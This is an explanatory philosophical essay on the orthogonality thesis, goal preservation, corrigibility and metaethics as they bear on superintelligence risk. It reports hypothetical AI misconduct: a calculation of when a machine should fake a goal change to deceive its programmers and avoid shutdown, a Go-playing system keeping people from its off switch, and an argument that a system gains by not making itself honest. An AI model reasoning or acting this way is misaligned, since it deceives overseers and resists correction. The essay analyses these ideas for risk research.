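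He later conceded that this reply is partly circular. It assumes that a machine can have a final goal that stays fixed under reflection, which is part of what his opponents doubt. There might be no such machines if, for example, objective moral truths motivated every mind that understood them. The paperclip calculation is sound for a system that judges everything by one fixed goal, but it can't show that a superintelligence would be such a system.

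### When giving up the goal serves it

A system with a fixed goal can still have a reason, based on that goal, to abandon it. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. The kidnapper threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. Obeying leads to far more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal and comes to sincerely care about ecosystems.

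A system that adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems because of a threat has learnt nothing about their value. A kidnapper who wanted paperclips could use the same threat to turn a protector of ecosystems into a paperclip maximiser.

The maximiser's answer also depends on its theory of rational choice. Causal decision theory compares what each option would bring about, and evidential decision theory compares what the agent should expect on learning that it had chosen each option. Both recommend obeying, but Häggström thinks that functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial rival, does not. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were settling what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in other agents' predictions about it. For example, a kidnapper who can read an agent's code has little reason to threaten it if the code shows that it never gives in.

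Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe many more cases in which a system would have reason to change its goal. They argue that changing the goal can produce more paperclips than keeping it and only behaving as if it had changed, because other agents may respond to the goal itself. This requires that the system care how others will treat it and that they can observe its goal, at least in part.

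The paper opens with a story in which this process leads a machine to care about people. A paperclip maximiser reaches roughly human intelligence, and its alarmed programmers consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise it would have no reason to keep the promise once it became powerful. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes. Later it adds the wishes of the rest of humanity, to reassure everyone else who might switch it off. By the time it is powerful enough to turn people into paperclips, it no longer wants to do so.

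In the story, the machine first considers faking the change. Suppose AlphaGo+++ faces the same choice. A real change would let it win 100 games. If it fakes the change and fools its programmers, it can kill everyone later and win 120, but if they see through it, they switch it off and it wins none. With a probability p of fooling them:

- real change: 100
- faked change: 120p

Faking is better when p is above about 0.83. The machine in the story expects its programmers to detect the deception. A more intelligent machine might have a better chance of deceiving them.

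If AlphaGo+++ made the change, the disputed sentence would become true of the system, which would presumably believe it. But the system would have made the change to avoid being switched off, without learning anything about the value of human life.

Miller and colleagues give other examples in which such changes need not make a system more moral. An agent bargaining over $100 might make itself hate getting less than $80. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies make them to torment it and unwittingly serve its original goal.

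Honesty can be a disadvantage too. A system might be defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it is strong, destroy it if it is weak, and only raid the fields if unsure. A system that cannot lie will say when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the system loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, an honest system loses 50 on average, while a known liar loses 10 every time because the attacker stays unsure. A system in this position would have a reason not to make itself honest.

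A system that comes to care about people through one bargain may also stop caring about them through a later one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip maximiser approved each change by the goal it had at the time, but it ended up opposed to paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change rule out any later change that was bad for paperclips. But allies trust a new goal less if the old one can still overrule it.

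These cases count against what Miller and colleagues call *strong* orthogonality, the claim that nearly any intelligence can go with nearly any final goal in every environment. They don't count against *weak* orthogonality, which requires only that some environment allow each combination. The standard argument for existential risk concerns a system far more powerful than any other agent. Such a system has nobody it needs to reassure, so it has the least reason to adopt a goal for our sake.

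### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow measures how strongly an agent tends to preserve its goals when we know nothing about what it wants. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to calculate which choices those desires would favour. As Bostrom predicted, he finds a bias towards keeping desires, but only in the weak sense that, given n options, Sia has a better than 1 in n chance of choosing the one that keeps its desires. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, even in this weak sense.

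One of Gallow's examples reverses the usual reasoning. Sia wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Each press of the left button gives it the sole goal of pressing the right one, and each press of the right button gives it the sole goal of pressing the left. Sia could keep its present goal by pressing the right button, but that would not advance the goal. It can make progress only by pressing the left button, which would make it give up the goal.

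Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't going to spend his life trying to become one. A system might likewise not protect its goal if doing so took too much time away from Go.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains the term as adopting suitable means to one's ends. In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will no longer want to paint it on the second. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, but doesn't press the button. When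 she stops painting on the second day, she no longer has that goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to any end she has.

The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows there won't be one unless she presses it. The paper's answer is that someone who still has a goal cannot yet have failed at it by abandoning it. The critic objects that this confuses irrationality with failure. A rational person can fail through bad luck, but Marian is irrational, in the critic's view, because she neglects a necessary means to her goal.

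Southan agreed in the discussion that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said that the argument predicts nothing about what agents will do. This leaves less to disagree about. Another participant wrote down two kinds of agent that help to show what remains. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the world at successive times, V₀ the agent's present way of valuing them, and V₁, V₂ and so on its later ways. The agent could maximise the expected value of either sum:

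- V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …
- V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that maximises the V₀ sum judges the whole future by its present values, so it normally protects those values from change. If Marian is like this, the critic is right about her. An agent that judges each moment by the values it will have then would want to adopt values that are easy to satisfy. For example, AlphaGo+++ could decide to count every passing second as a win. This would change its goal drastically without making it more ethical.

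*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a related result that Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter proved in 2016. Self-modification is harmless to an agent's original goal exactly when the agent evaluates the future with its current utility function. It is dangerous for a "hedonistic" agent, which uses whatever utility function it will have later, and risky for an "ignorant" agent, which may change its goal out of indifference because it doesn't foresee how the change will affect its actions. If the original goal is u = w, an agent that uses its current utility function therefore keeps its reason to kill us.

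If goal preservation depends on how a goal is constructed, designers might be able to construct goals that an agent wouldn't try to preserve. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) formally defines a *corrigible* goal as one that gives an agent no incentive to stop people from updating it. The paper also gives a test for ruling out goals that encourage an agent to change them deliberately. The test caps the value of having the goal changed at the value of having it preserved, and a goal fails if the cap alters which actions are best. In the paperclip ultimatum, obeying is worth 10¹⁷ paperclips and refusing is worth none. With the cap, obeying is also worth none, so it is no longer better than refusing, and the maximiser's goal fails the test.

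If AlphaGo+++ had a corrigible goal, it wouldn't have to discover for itself that killing people is bad. Its designers could add the prohibition if they noticed in time that it was missing.

### Ideal agents and built ones

AIXI, the idealised agent from the online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, is the purest case of an agent with a fixed goal. Armstrong notes in *General purpose intelligence* that it performs as well as any agent can, up to a constant, with whatever utility function it is given. But the objection that AIXI can't reason about its goal is serious here, because the utility function is part of the formula that defines the agent, and rewriting it is not one of the actions the formula compares. AIXI therefore shows that extreme capability is compatible with a narrow goal, but not that a narrow goal would survive reflection.

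Armstrong partly fills this gap by imagining an agent like AIXI that is given the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. The agent would presumably look for a design whose goal stays fixed even if the machine could reflect. Anyone who thinks reflection must overturn the goal has to hold that no such design exists, however much intelligence and time go into finding one. Armstrong is right to ask for an argument for such a strong claim. But he has shown at most that a stable design is possible, and engineers may build a different one.

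Armstrong acknowledges that many real designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function. We can always describe an agent that makes a finite number of decisions *as if* it were maximising some utility function, but the description may fit its behaviour perfectly without corresponding to anything the agent consults when it considers a new goal. The argument for goal preservation requires a criterion that the agent does consult, since the paperclip maximiser keeps its goal because it judges a new goal by how many paperclips would result.

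A trained system might instead have conflicting tendencies. If training had given a Go-playing system both a drive to win and some reluctance to hurt people, reflection might strengthen either at the expense of the other, even without an outside threat. This could make the system safer, or it could remove the only thing restraining it.

Dung sees some evidence that current training methods separate goals from intelligence. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to maximise a specified reward, and even very simple rewards can produce very capable systems. Some programs have learnt to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended, and their skill did not lead them to adopt a better goal. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system for the full range of real-world tasks with any reward they chose. He also doubts that the point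 applies to systems trained in other ways, because their final goals are harder to identify.

The results about ideal agents apply to a built system only as far as the system resembles one. They refute the claim that intelligence by itself guarantees revision, because a single coherent agent that keeps a bad goal is a counterexample. They give much weaker grounds for predicting that a trained system will keep the goals it starts with. A system might also come to resemble an ideal agent more closely over time. Miller and colleagues, following Omohundro, expect a somewhat irrational system to make itself more rational, since rational agents usually achieve more. A system with conflicting tendencies could thus turn itself into one with a fixed goal, and that goal would depend on which tendency prevailed.

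### Where reflection could settle

Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing a system's final goal as a point in the space of all possible goals, and its revisions as a path through that space. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a path can end at almost any point. If every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers an objective morality and acts on it, all paths end at the same point. Paths could also lead to a limited number of end points, or a path might never settle.

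A simplified case with only one number to revise shows how these possibilities differ. Let c again be the weight a system gives to sparing people, and suppose it revises c many times by a fixed rule:

| Rule for each revision | Starting from c = 0 | Starting from c = 4 | Starting from c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave c alone | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Halve the distance to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Halve the distance to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
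| Halve the distance to 0 or 10, whichever is nearer | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The two rules in the middle illustrate the contraction mapping theorem, which *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) uses to design systems whose goals settle down. If each revision shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a fixed proportion, repeated revision leads every starting point to the same end point. The paper compares this result to what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and judgements fit together and no longer need adjusting. But the theorem holds whether the end point is 10 or 0, so showing that reflection leads all systems to the same goal would not show that the goal includes concern for humans.

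Competition could also make goals converge. Miller and colleagues describe a world crowded with equally advanced AIs, where any system that falls slightly behind its neighbours does not survive. If the systems can't agree to limit the competition, each has to give up nearly everything it values and adopt whatever goal best helps it survive. They may all end up with almost the same goal.

Armstrong thinks systems are unlikely to converge on a small set of goals. Designers who wanted a system to have some other goal would do everything they could to prevent convergence, so it would require them to fail even when they see it coming. He also asks why failed attempts should lead to a few goals when accidents and bugs could just as easily produce many different ones. This reasoning is stronger against the idea that all systems would end up with the same goal than against the idea that only some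 goals are stable.

One reader of Müller and Cannon's paper imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who become far more intelligent. Each might drop many confused beliefs and still prefer their original country, because the preference came from history rather than reasoning. If goals work this way, reflection would eliminate some of them but would give no basis for choosing among the rest.

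Häggström calls the set of starting points that lead to a given end its *basin of attraction*. If the number of end points is limited, he thinks the main task for designers would be to find out which are good for people and start the system in the right basin. Under the last rule in the table, a system that starts just above 5 will come to care about people as much as reflection allows, while one that starts just below 5 will gradually stop caring. AlphaGo+++ starts at zero and will stay there.

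## Metaethics: what if killing is objectively wrong?

AlphaGo+++ stays at zero because it can judge a new goal only by the goal it already has. An objective moral truth might give it another standard. Suppose killing people is wrong in the way that 7 is prime, whatever anyone thinks or wants. The disputed sentence could then mean that killing all humans is objectively bad, everything else being equal, and it could be true even if the killer were a machine that valued only Go. Whether the machine would spare anyone as a result depends on several further claims, most of which philosophers dispute.

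### Two descriptions of a massacre

Häggström's two rewritings of the disputed sentence, one about violations of the Ten Commandments and the other about pleasure minus suffering, leave out the machine's goal. The first may be false. Killing eight billion people adds eight billion violations of the commandment against killing, but it also prevents every violation the victims would have gone on to commit, such as stealing or lying. If they would have averaged more than one each, the total goes down. Häggström supposes that the sentence is true, which we can grant if we count only the machine's own violations.

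People are often like his Go player, which could accept both sentences and carry on with its plan. An atheist may know that Leviticus forbids eating prawns and still eat them. Words such as "violation" and "suffering" put most of us off whatever they describe because we already want to avoid violations and suffering.

The atheist, though, accepts that Leviticus forbids prawns without accepting that eating them is wrong. Häggström's two sentences likewise describe features that might make killing wrong, without stating that it is. They show that a system could accept a morally loaded description and not care, but not whether it could accept that killing is *wrong* and not care. Häggström thinks the existence of objective moral truths is the best hope of making the machine care, but that it would not be enough.

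### The three conditions

Häggström argues that three things have to be true together before we can count on a superintelligence to act morally:

1. *Moral realism*: some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.
2. *Moral knowability*: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what these truths are. Häggström calls this "moral cognitivism", a term that usually stands for the view that moral judgements express beliefs.
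3. *Motivational internalism*: whoever sincerely judges an act morally required is motivated to do it. Häggström needs a strong form, in which any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth actually obeys it.

He names the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

If realism is false, AlphaGo+++ could learn everything there is to know without finding a fact that makes its plan wrong. Müller and Cannon consider this as a way to rescue the orthogonality thesis, since reflection would be pointless if any goal were as good as any other. They object that people who take this view can call AI a risk only according to their own ethics, and have no way to discuss the matter with someone who would welcome human extinction. Häggström, who is sceptical of realism, calls this a straw man and says he discusses ethics almost daily. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks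 moral statements express attitudes but is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong. So we could give up realism and still condemn the machine, but its different attitudes would not be a mistake that more intelligence could correct.

If realism is true and knowability is false, there is a moral truth that the machine may never find. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died is an objective fact, but no amount of intelligence will recover it. Moral truths might be unknowable for a different reason, for example if understanding them required having felt pain. A system that looked for moral truths and reached the wrong answer could also end up following a false morality, fully convinced that it was right.

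If internalism is false, the machine could discover that killing is wrong and treat this as one more fact, like the rule about prawns. Müller and Cannon connect moral insight without motivation to weakness of will. The connection is loose, because a weak-willed person wants to do the right thing but gives in to temptation, whereas AlphaGo+++ would have no such wish. They also ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all is possible, and whether it would be an existential risk. Such a system probably wouldn't be, but AlphaGo+++ lacks only moral motivation and is extremely motivated to win at Go.

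Even if internalism is true, the form philosophers usually have in mind is too weak for Häggström's purposes. Many internalists say that moral judgement brings only some motivation, which other motives can override. In u = w − cd, judging that killing is wrong would then guarantee only that c is above zero, and a c of 0.5 would not protect anyone. Dung adds that many philosophers accept only a conditional form, in which moral judgement motivates people who are, say, psychologically normal or practically rational. It isn't clear what psychological normality would mean for a machine that plays Go.

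If all three conditions hold in their strong forms, the earlier argument that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal no longer works. Häggström remarks that such a universe would be very kind, since its laws would let matter become intelligent and guarantee that sufficiently intelligent matter works for the good. That sounds too good to be true, but this impression isn't an argument against any of the conditions.

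### The case for moral discovery

Müller and Cannon trace the idea that reason leads to morality to Immanuel Kant. On their reading, he held that greater rationality brings both a better understanding of what is moral and a stronger motivation to do it. David Hume denied this and thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire.

A modern defender of the moral-reasoning reply can argue that a machine capable of taking over the world would need very general reasoning abilities. It would have to master calculus, and it would surely know that nobody can be a married bachelor. It would know these truths through reasoning rather than observation. Moral truths, if they exist, may well be knowable in the same way, and we would need a special explanation of why a mind that could find all the others would miss these.

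Defenders add that imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. We can also imagine a brilliant machine that is right about everything except evolution, but we don't expect one to exist, because the abilities that made it right about everything else would also lead it to accept evolution. Human history gives some support to the same idea. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but those brains went on to prove theorems about infinite sets and, if realism is true, may also have discovered that the pain of strangers matters. Training a machine to win at Go might similarly produce a mind that can reason about other subjects.

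This is a serious argument, and its opponents can't dismiss it by saying that intelligence is merely instrumental, because the machine is dangerous only if it can reason about almost anything. The weak part is the comparison with mathematics. If AlphaGo+++ gets its calculus wrong, its robots fall over and it loses games. If it rejects evolution, it will mispredict how viruses change. But if it wrongly believes that killing is fine, all its predictions about people, power stations and Go can still come true, so there is no obvious way for failed predictions to correct that belief. A mistake in pure mathematics, which may have no practical use either, can at least lead to a contradiction, but there is no contradiction in u = w.

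Supporters of moral discovery also appeal to an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom discusses. A man cares about pain as everyone else does, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day, and when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. His preference seems irrational. The supporters argue that an ideally rational mind would surely notice that the day of the week is irrelevant, and would notice in the same way that paperclips aren't worth pursuing.

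But Parfit's man has no false beliefs. He knows how much Tuesday will hurt and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but points out that he could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence. So if Parfit is right that the man is irrational, rationality requires more than intelligence in this sense, and a more intelligent machine need not be more rational. The man's indifference would make him bad at minimizing pain over his whole life, because he would keep scheduling it for Tuesdays, but it would hardly affect how well he plays Go.

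Some philosophers have tried to derive morality from what every agent must accept, whatever its goal. *General purpose intelligence* cites Alan Gewirth's 1978 book *Reason and Morality*, which A. Kornai proposed in 2013 as a starting point for research on the morality of AI. Applied to AlphaGo+++, Gewirth's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system acts in order to win, so it must regard winning as good.
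2. It can't win unless it is free to act and in working order, so it must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. It must therefore claim a right to them, which others ought to respect.
4. It has this claim simply because it is an agent, so it must accept that all other agents, including humans, have the same right.

If every step were valid, a system that killed people would contradict itself, and a superintelligence should be good at avoiding contradictions. But the third step looks doubtful, because needing something is different from claiming a right to it. AlphaGo+++ needs electricity and will do what it can to keep us away from the off switch. It can recognise that we will fight for our lives just as it would fight for its power supply, and still try to win that fight without contradicting itself.

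### How orthogonality could survive moral truth

Suppose nevertheless that Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true, and his paper suggests four ways:

- *A stronger desire.* The agent is moved by its moral belief, but it has a standing desire that always wins.
- *A missing belief.* An agent can be as intelligent as you like without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
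- *An alien mind.* A system could be extremely good at reaching goals and contain nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires.
- *A missing faculty.* An agent could be a perfect instrumental reasoner and lack something else that full rationality, or a full understanding of moral facts, requires.

When a stronger desire overrides the moral belief, c is positive but too small. People can overcome strong instincts by thinking about them, but usually with the help of something else they care about, as when a person gives up drinking for the sake of his children. A system that wants only to win at Go would have only the moral belief to draw on.

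To predict how people will resist being turned into paperclips, a machine has to know what they *believe* about right and wrong, which isn't the same as knowing what is right and wrong. An anthropologist may be able to predict who will be shocked by a broken taboo, and how much, without thinking that the taboo has any authority over her. This answers an objection to the missing belief and the missing faculty, which is that the machine can't predict resistance well without understanding morality, so if understanding morality motivates, planning the war would convert the machine to our side. A machine powerful enough to ignore our resistance wouldn't even need to know what we believe about morality.

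Bostrom's four suggestions show only that certain minds are possible. Someone could accept all four and still expect most of the machines we build to discover morality and act on it. That would be a prediction about engineering, and metaethics alone doesn't support it.

### The amoralist

Häggström set out the argument from the three conditions in an earlier paper, without endorsing its conclusion. In reply, Dung grants all three, including a strong form of internalism that isn't limited to normal or rational agents, but denies that they would make a clever machine good.

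His reply relies on what philosophers call the *amoralist*. An example is a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives her students wise advice, but has no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Externalists offer her as a counterexample to internalism, because she judges that she ought to help others but isn't moved to help them. Internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that she is making genuine moral judgements. Perhaps she uses "ought" to mean something like "what people call right", or has never really grasped the concept.

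Dung then imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong but still turns all humans into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this and implies only that the machine's moral judgement was not genuine, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting".

I think anyone who believes internalism is true because of what moral words mean has to accept this conclusion. Defining moral words differently wouldn't change what anyone is motivated to do, just as deciding that only people who can float count as "swimmers" wouldn't make anyone less likely to drown.

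Dung's argument also creates a problem for the conditions. If knowing that killing is wrong requires judging that it is, and judging requires motivation, then a machine without that motivation doesn't know that killing is wrong. Intelligence would then not be enough for moral knowledge, and moral knowability would be false. To save it, one would have to show that sufficient intelligence brings the right motivation with it, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

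Some internalists hold a stronger view than the one Dung considers. In the Kantian tradition, moral requirements are requirements of reason, so they apply to every rational agent regardless of what it wants. For a Kantian, an agent that understands why killing is wrong and remains indifferent is reasoning badly, like someone who accepts that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human, but won't accept that Socrates is mortal. Dung says that the amoralist's failure to make genuine moral judgements has nothing to do with her intelligence. A Kantian would say that her indifference is a failure of reasoning, and that we should expect a superintelligence to reason better. Dung defines internalism as the view that a person who makes a moral judgement "has a reason or is motivated" to act, but he discusses only motivation, so his argument as it stands doesn't answer the Kantian.

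It can be extended to do so, at least partly. A reason may apply to an agent without moving it. Many smokers, for example, have good reason to quit but keep smoking. The Kantian will reply that these smokers are not fully rational. That is true, but the machine may not be rational in the Kantian's demanding sense either, and Bostrom's missing faculty allows for this. Müller and Cannon could refuse to call such a machine generally intelligent, but it could still be good enough at planning to defeat us.

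The Kantian needs evidence that any machine able to win a war against humanity would also have to be responsive to moral reasons. Dung places this burden on critics of the orthogonality thesis, and I think he is right. We can learn what the machine ought to do from an argument about the nature of moral requirements, but we need to know how minds work to say whether it could be built without the ability to care. Psychopaths are the usual human test case, and whether their reasoning is intact is a question for psychologists.

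### Morality without us

If all three conditions are true, the superintelligence does what is objectively right. Whether people survive depends on what that is, and under realism it could be something we don't like.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires everyone to produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A superintelligence that followed it would have a strong reason to turn all available matter into *hedonium*, the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the system would kill us and turn our matter into hedonium too.

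The disputed sentence could be perfectly true in this situation. Take the hedonist for whom human lives contain 70 units of net pleasure, and suppose that the same matter could be made into hedonium containing 7,000:

- kill everyone, with everything else equal: −70
- kill everyone and make hedonium: 7,000 − 70 = +6,930

The superintelligence could know that killing all humans is objectively bad, everything else being equal, and be sincerely motivated by this knowledge. It would still kill us, because other reasons can outweigh the badness of killing, and here the value of the hedonium does.

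Bostrom suggests a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe would become hedonium, but we would keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, which is about one part in a hundred billion. A superintelligence bound to obey hedonistic utilitarianism would have to refuse, because the preserve would still mean giving up an enormous amount of pleasure, and the theory makes no exception for a small share of the total. Häggström explains that the compromise makes sense only if hedonistic utilitarianism is true and the Tall Order is not, since the designers could then choose the machine's values and would have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

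Müller and Cannon make a similar concession. They think there are some arguments, for example in an evolutionary framework, that human extinction is ethically best, and that these might persuade a superintelligence. They add that extinction might not involve harming anyone, presumably because people could just stop having children. They don't advocate this position, and they say that if it were correct, talk of existential "risk" would lose its point. Dung likewise allows that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause our extinction, and thinks that in that case we probably ought not to resist.

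Perhaps we ought not to. But people who give the moral-reasoning reply usually mean to reassure us that we will live, and for that they need a fourth condition, that the true morality forbids killing humans even to replace them with something better. Many moral theories do forbid it. If each person has a right to life that no amount of pleasure for others can override, the hedonium plan is wrong. However, realists can't choose such a theory for its reassuring consequences, because they hold that moral truth doesn't depend on what we want.

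### What philosophers believe

The largest survey of professional philosophers covers two of the three conditions. In 2020 its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers to take part, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. According to the PhilPapers Survey's *Survey Results*, 1,429 of them gave an answer on moral motivation. Dung reports separate figures for specialists in metaethics. The percentages are for those who accept or lean towards each view:

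| View | All respondents | Metaethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.1 | 65.35 |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1 | 25.88 |
| Motivational internalism | 41.01 | 41.18 |
| Motivational externalism | 39.33 | 44.80 |

Realism has a clear majority in both groups, and internalism has one in neither. Of those who answered the question on motivation, another 11.69 per cent were undecided and 6.30 per cent found it too unclear. Opinion has also shifted. Among comparable departments, internalism led externalism by 34.91 to 29.75 per cent in 2009, but by 2020 externalism was ahead by 33.18 to 29.63. (These shares are lower because they also count people who skipped the question or didn't know the topic.)

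The PhilPapers Survey had no question about whether moral truths can be known. It does report that 69.25 per cent of respondents favour "cognitivism", but in the usual sense of the word, not Häggström's. Dung notes that moral scepticism plays only a minor role in current debates. That may be because philosophers are confident that *humans* have some moral knowledge, but this doesn't tell us whether a machine with a very different mind could acquire it.

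In the same survey, 18.9 per cent favoured a Kantian account of practical reason, 30.6 per cent a Humean one and 38.7 per cent an Aristotelian one. Just 12.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person's well-being consists in pleasure or other experiences, so the theory behind hedonium probably has few supporters.

It is tempting to multiply the metaethicists' shares for realism and internalism:

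0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27

This calculation goes wrong in two ways. First, it assumes that metaethicists' views on the two questions are unrelated. If the same people answered both, the shares alone would allow the proportion who are both realists and internalists to be anywhere from 6.5 per cent (with the least possible overlap) to 41.2 per cent (if every internalist is a realist). Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely to be externalists, which would put the true figure below 27 per cent. The connection may be modest, because the survey lists no correlation stronger than 0.22 between internalism and the other main questions, where 1 is a perfect match. But philosophers' answers to some questions are certainly related. Econlib (2010) reported a correlation of 0.57 between moral realism and cognitivism in the 2009 survey, and described even that as surprisingly low for two views so close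 in meaning.

The other mistake is more basic. Even if we knew exactly what share of philosophers held both views, that share would not be the probability that the views are right. The survey's organisers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth at all. They also asked about internalism in general, which includes the weak and conditional forms that would not control a superintelligence.

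Still, the survey gives us good reason not to treat realism as a fringe belief, and equally good reason not to treat the full set of claims as established. When specialists have studied the same arguments for years and still divide 41 to 45 on internalism, a confident outsider has probably overlooked something. I would give the survey little weight beyond that. Most of the debate about moral motivation concerns human beings, nearly all of whom already care about other people, and philosophers' intuitions about them may be a poor guide to a mind trained to play Go.

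### Combining the conditions

To estimate the probability that all the conditions hold, a person has to use her own degrees of belief and account for how the conditions affect one another. Suppose she gives realism a probability of 0.6 and thinks that, if realism is true, there is a 0.7 chance that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover the moral truth. If she gives strong internalism a probability of 0.4, multiplying the three numbers gives 0.168.

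But her 0.4 may be an average. Suppose that, like Dung, she thinks realism makes externalism more likely, so that she gives internalism 0.25 if realism is true and 0.625 if it is false. Her overall figure is still 0.4:

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.4

Only the 0.25 is relevant to the package, since the package requires realism. If knowability makes no further difference to her view of internalism, the right calculation is

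0.6 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.105.

She then has to consider the fourth condition. Suppose she thinks that a superintelligence outside human control has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if the package fails. If the package is true, everyone dies only if objective morality requires it, and she puts the chance of that at 20 per cent. Her total risk is

0.105 × 0.2 + 0.895 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47.

The possibility of moral discovery lowers the risk by about three percentage points. If she thought it 80 per cent likely that morality would favour replacing us, the risk would rise to about 53 per cent, and she should prefer that the machine never reason about ethics.

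None of these numbers is an estimate. Häggström is unsure how to assign probabilities to a metaethical claim, which standard decision theory may not cover. He argues only that the probability of the Tall Order should be between zero and one, so the Tall Order can lower the risk from AI but can't eliminate it. He also insists that a risk above zero need not be tiny, and puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent.

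By the same arithmetic, a person who relied on the moral-reasoning reply alone to lower her estimate of the risk from 50 per cent to 1 per cent would have to be 98 per cent sure that all three conditions hold, even if she had no doubt that the true morality protects human beings. If she were equally confident in each condition, given the ones before it, she would have to be more than 99 per cent sure of each.

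## Studies of humans: do moral knowledge and reasoning change behaviour?

Both sides of the dispute use humans as evidence. Müller and Cannon think a generally intelligent machine could revise a bad goal because people do. They note that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. For example, a woman with a job offer abroad may have to work out whether her career matters more to her than living near her parents. She can do this because she cares about both. AlphaGo+++ has only one final goal, so it never faces such a conflict.

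Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples of the amoralist, who can say what is wrong but doesn't mind doing it. If so, even humans can know that killing is wrong without being moved by that knowledge.

Human studies offer only indirect evidence, because nobody can run an experiment on killing all humans. Researchers have studied how offenders judge hypothetical killings, how intelligence relates to violent crime, and whether philosophers and students act on their moral opinions.

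### Railton's hypothesis

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) argues in detail for a "root connection" between learning in general and learning to respond to moral considerations. Dung disputes this connection.

He starts with babies. An infant can't check that her eyes are reliable before she uses them, since she would need them for the check. She has to trust them first and correct her mistakes as she goes. She has to trust other people in the same way, because most of what she needs to learn comes from them. She also has to predict what they will do, and by nine months she can work out what someone is trying to do from how they behave.

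The same abilities appear in early moral behaviour. In their second year, children try to help an adult who is failing at a task, even a stranger, without needing the offer of a reward. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. Railton says a two-year-old is about as good as a chimpanzee of the same age at solving problems alone. But two-year-olds also join in shared tasks and divide the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees don't do, and he thinks this difference made language and culture possible.

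Railton finds a similar overlap in adults. Brain imaging suggests that moral judgement relies on a network that is also used for memory, imagining the future and understanding other minds. His students' answers to moral puzzles seem to depend on how they understand other people. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you beckon a man onto the track, where his body will stop it. Between 60 and 70 per cent say you shouldn't beckon him. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a bystander who sees you wave steps onto it and dies. Between 70 and 90 per cent say you should wave, although the numbers of dead and saved are the same. Most would trust a roommate less if the roommate had beckoned, but not if the roommate had waved, so Railton thinks the students are asking what kind of person would do such a thing. He calls these classroom polls only suggestive.

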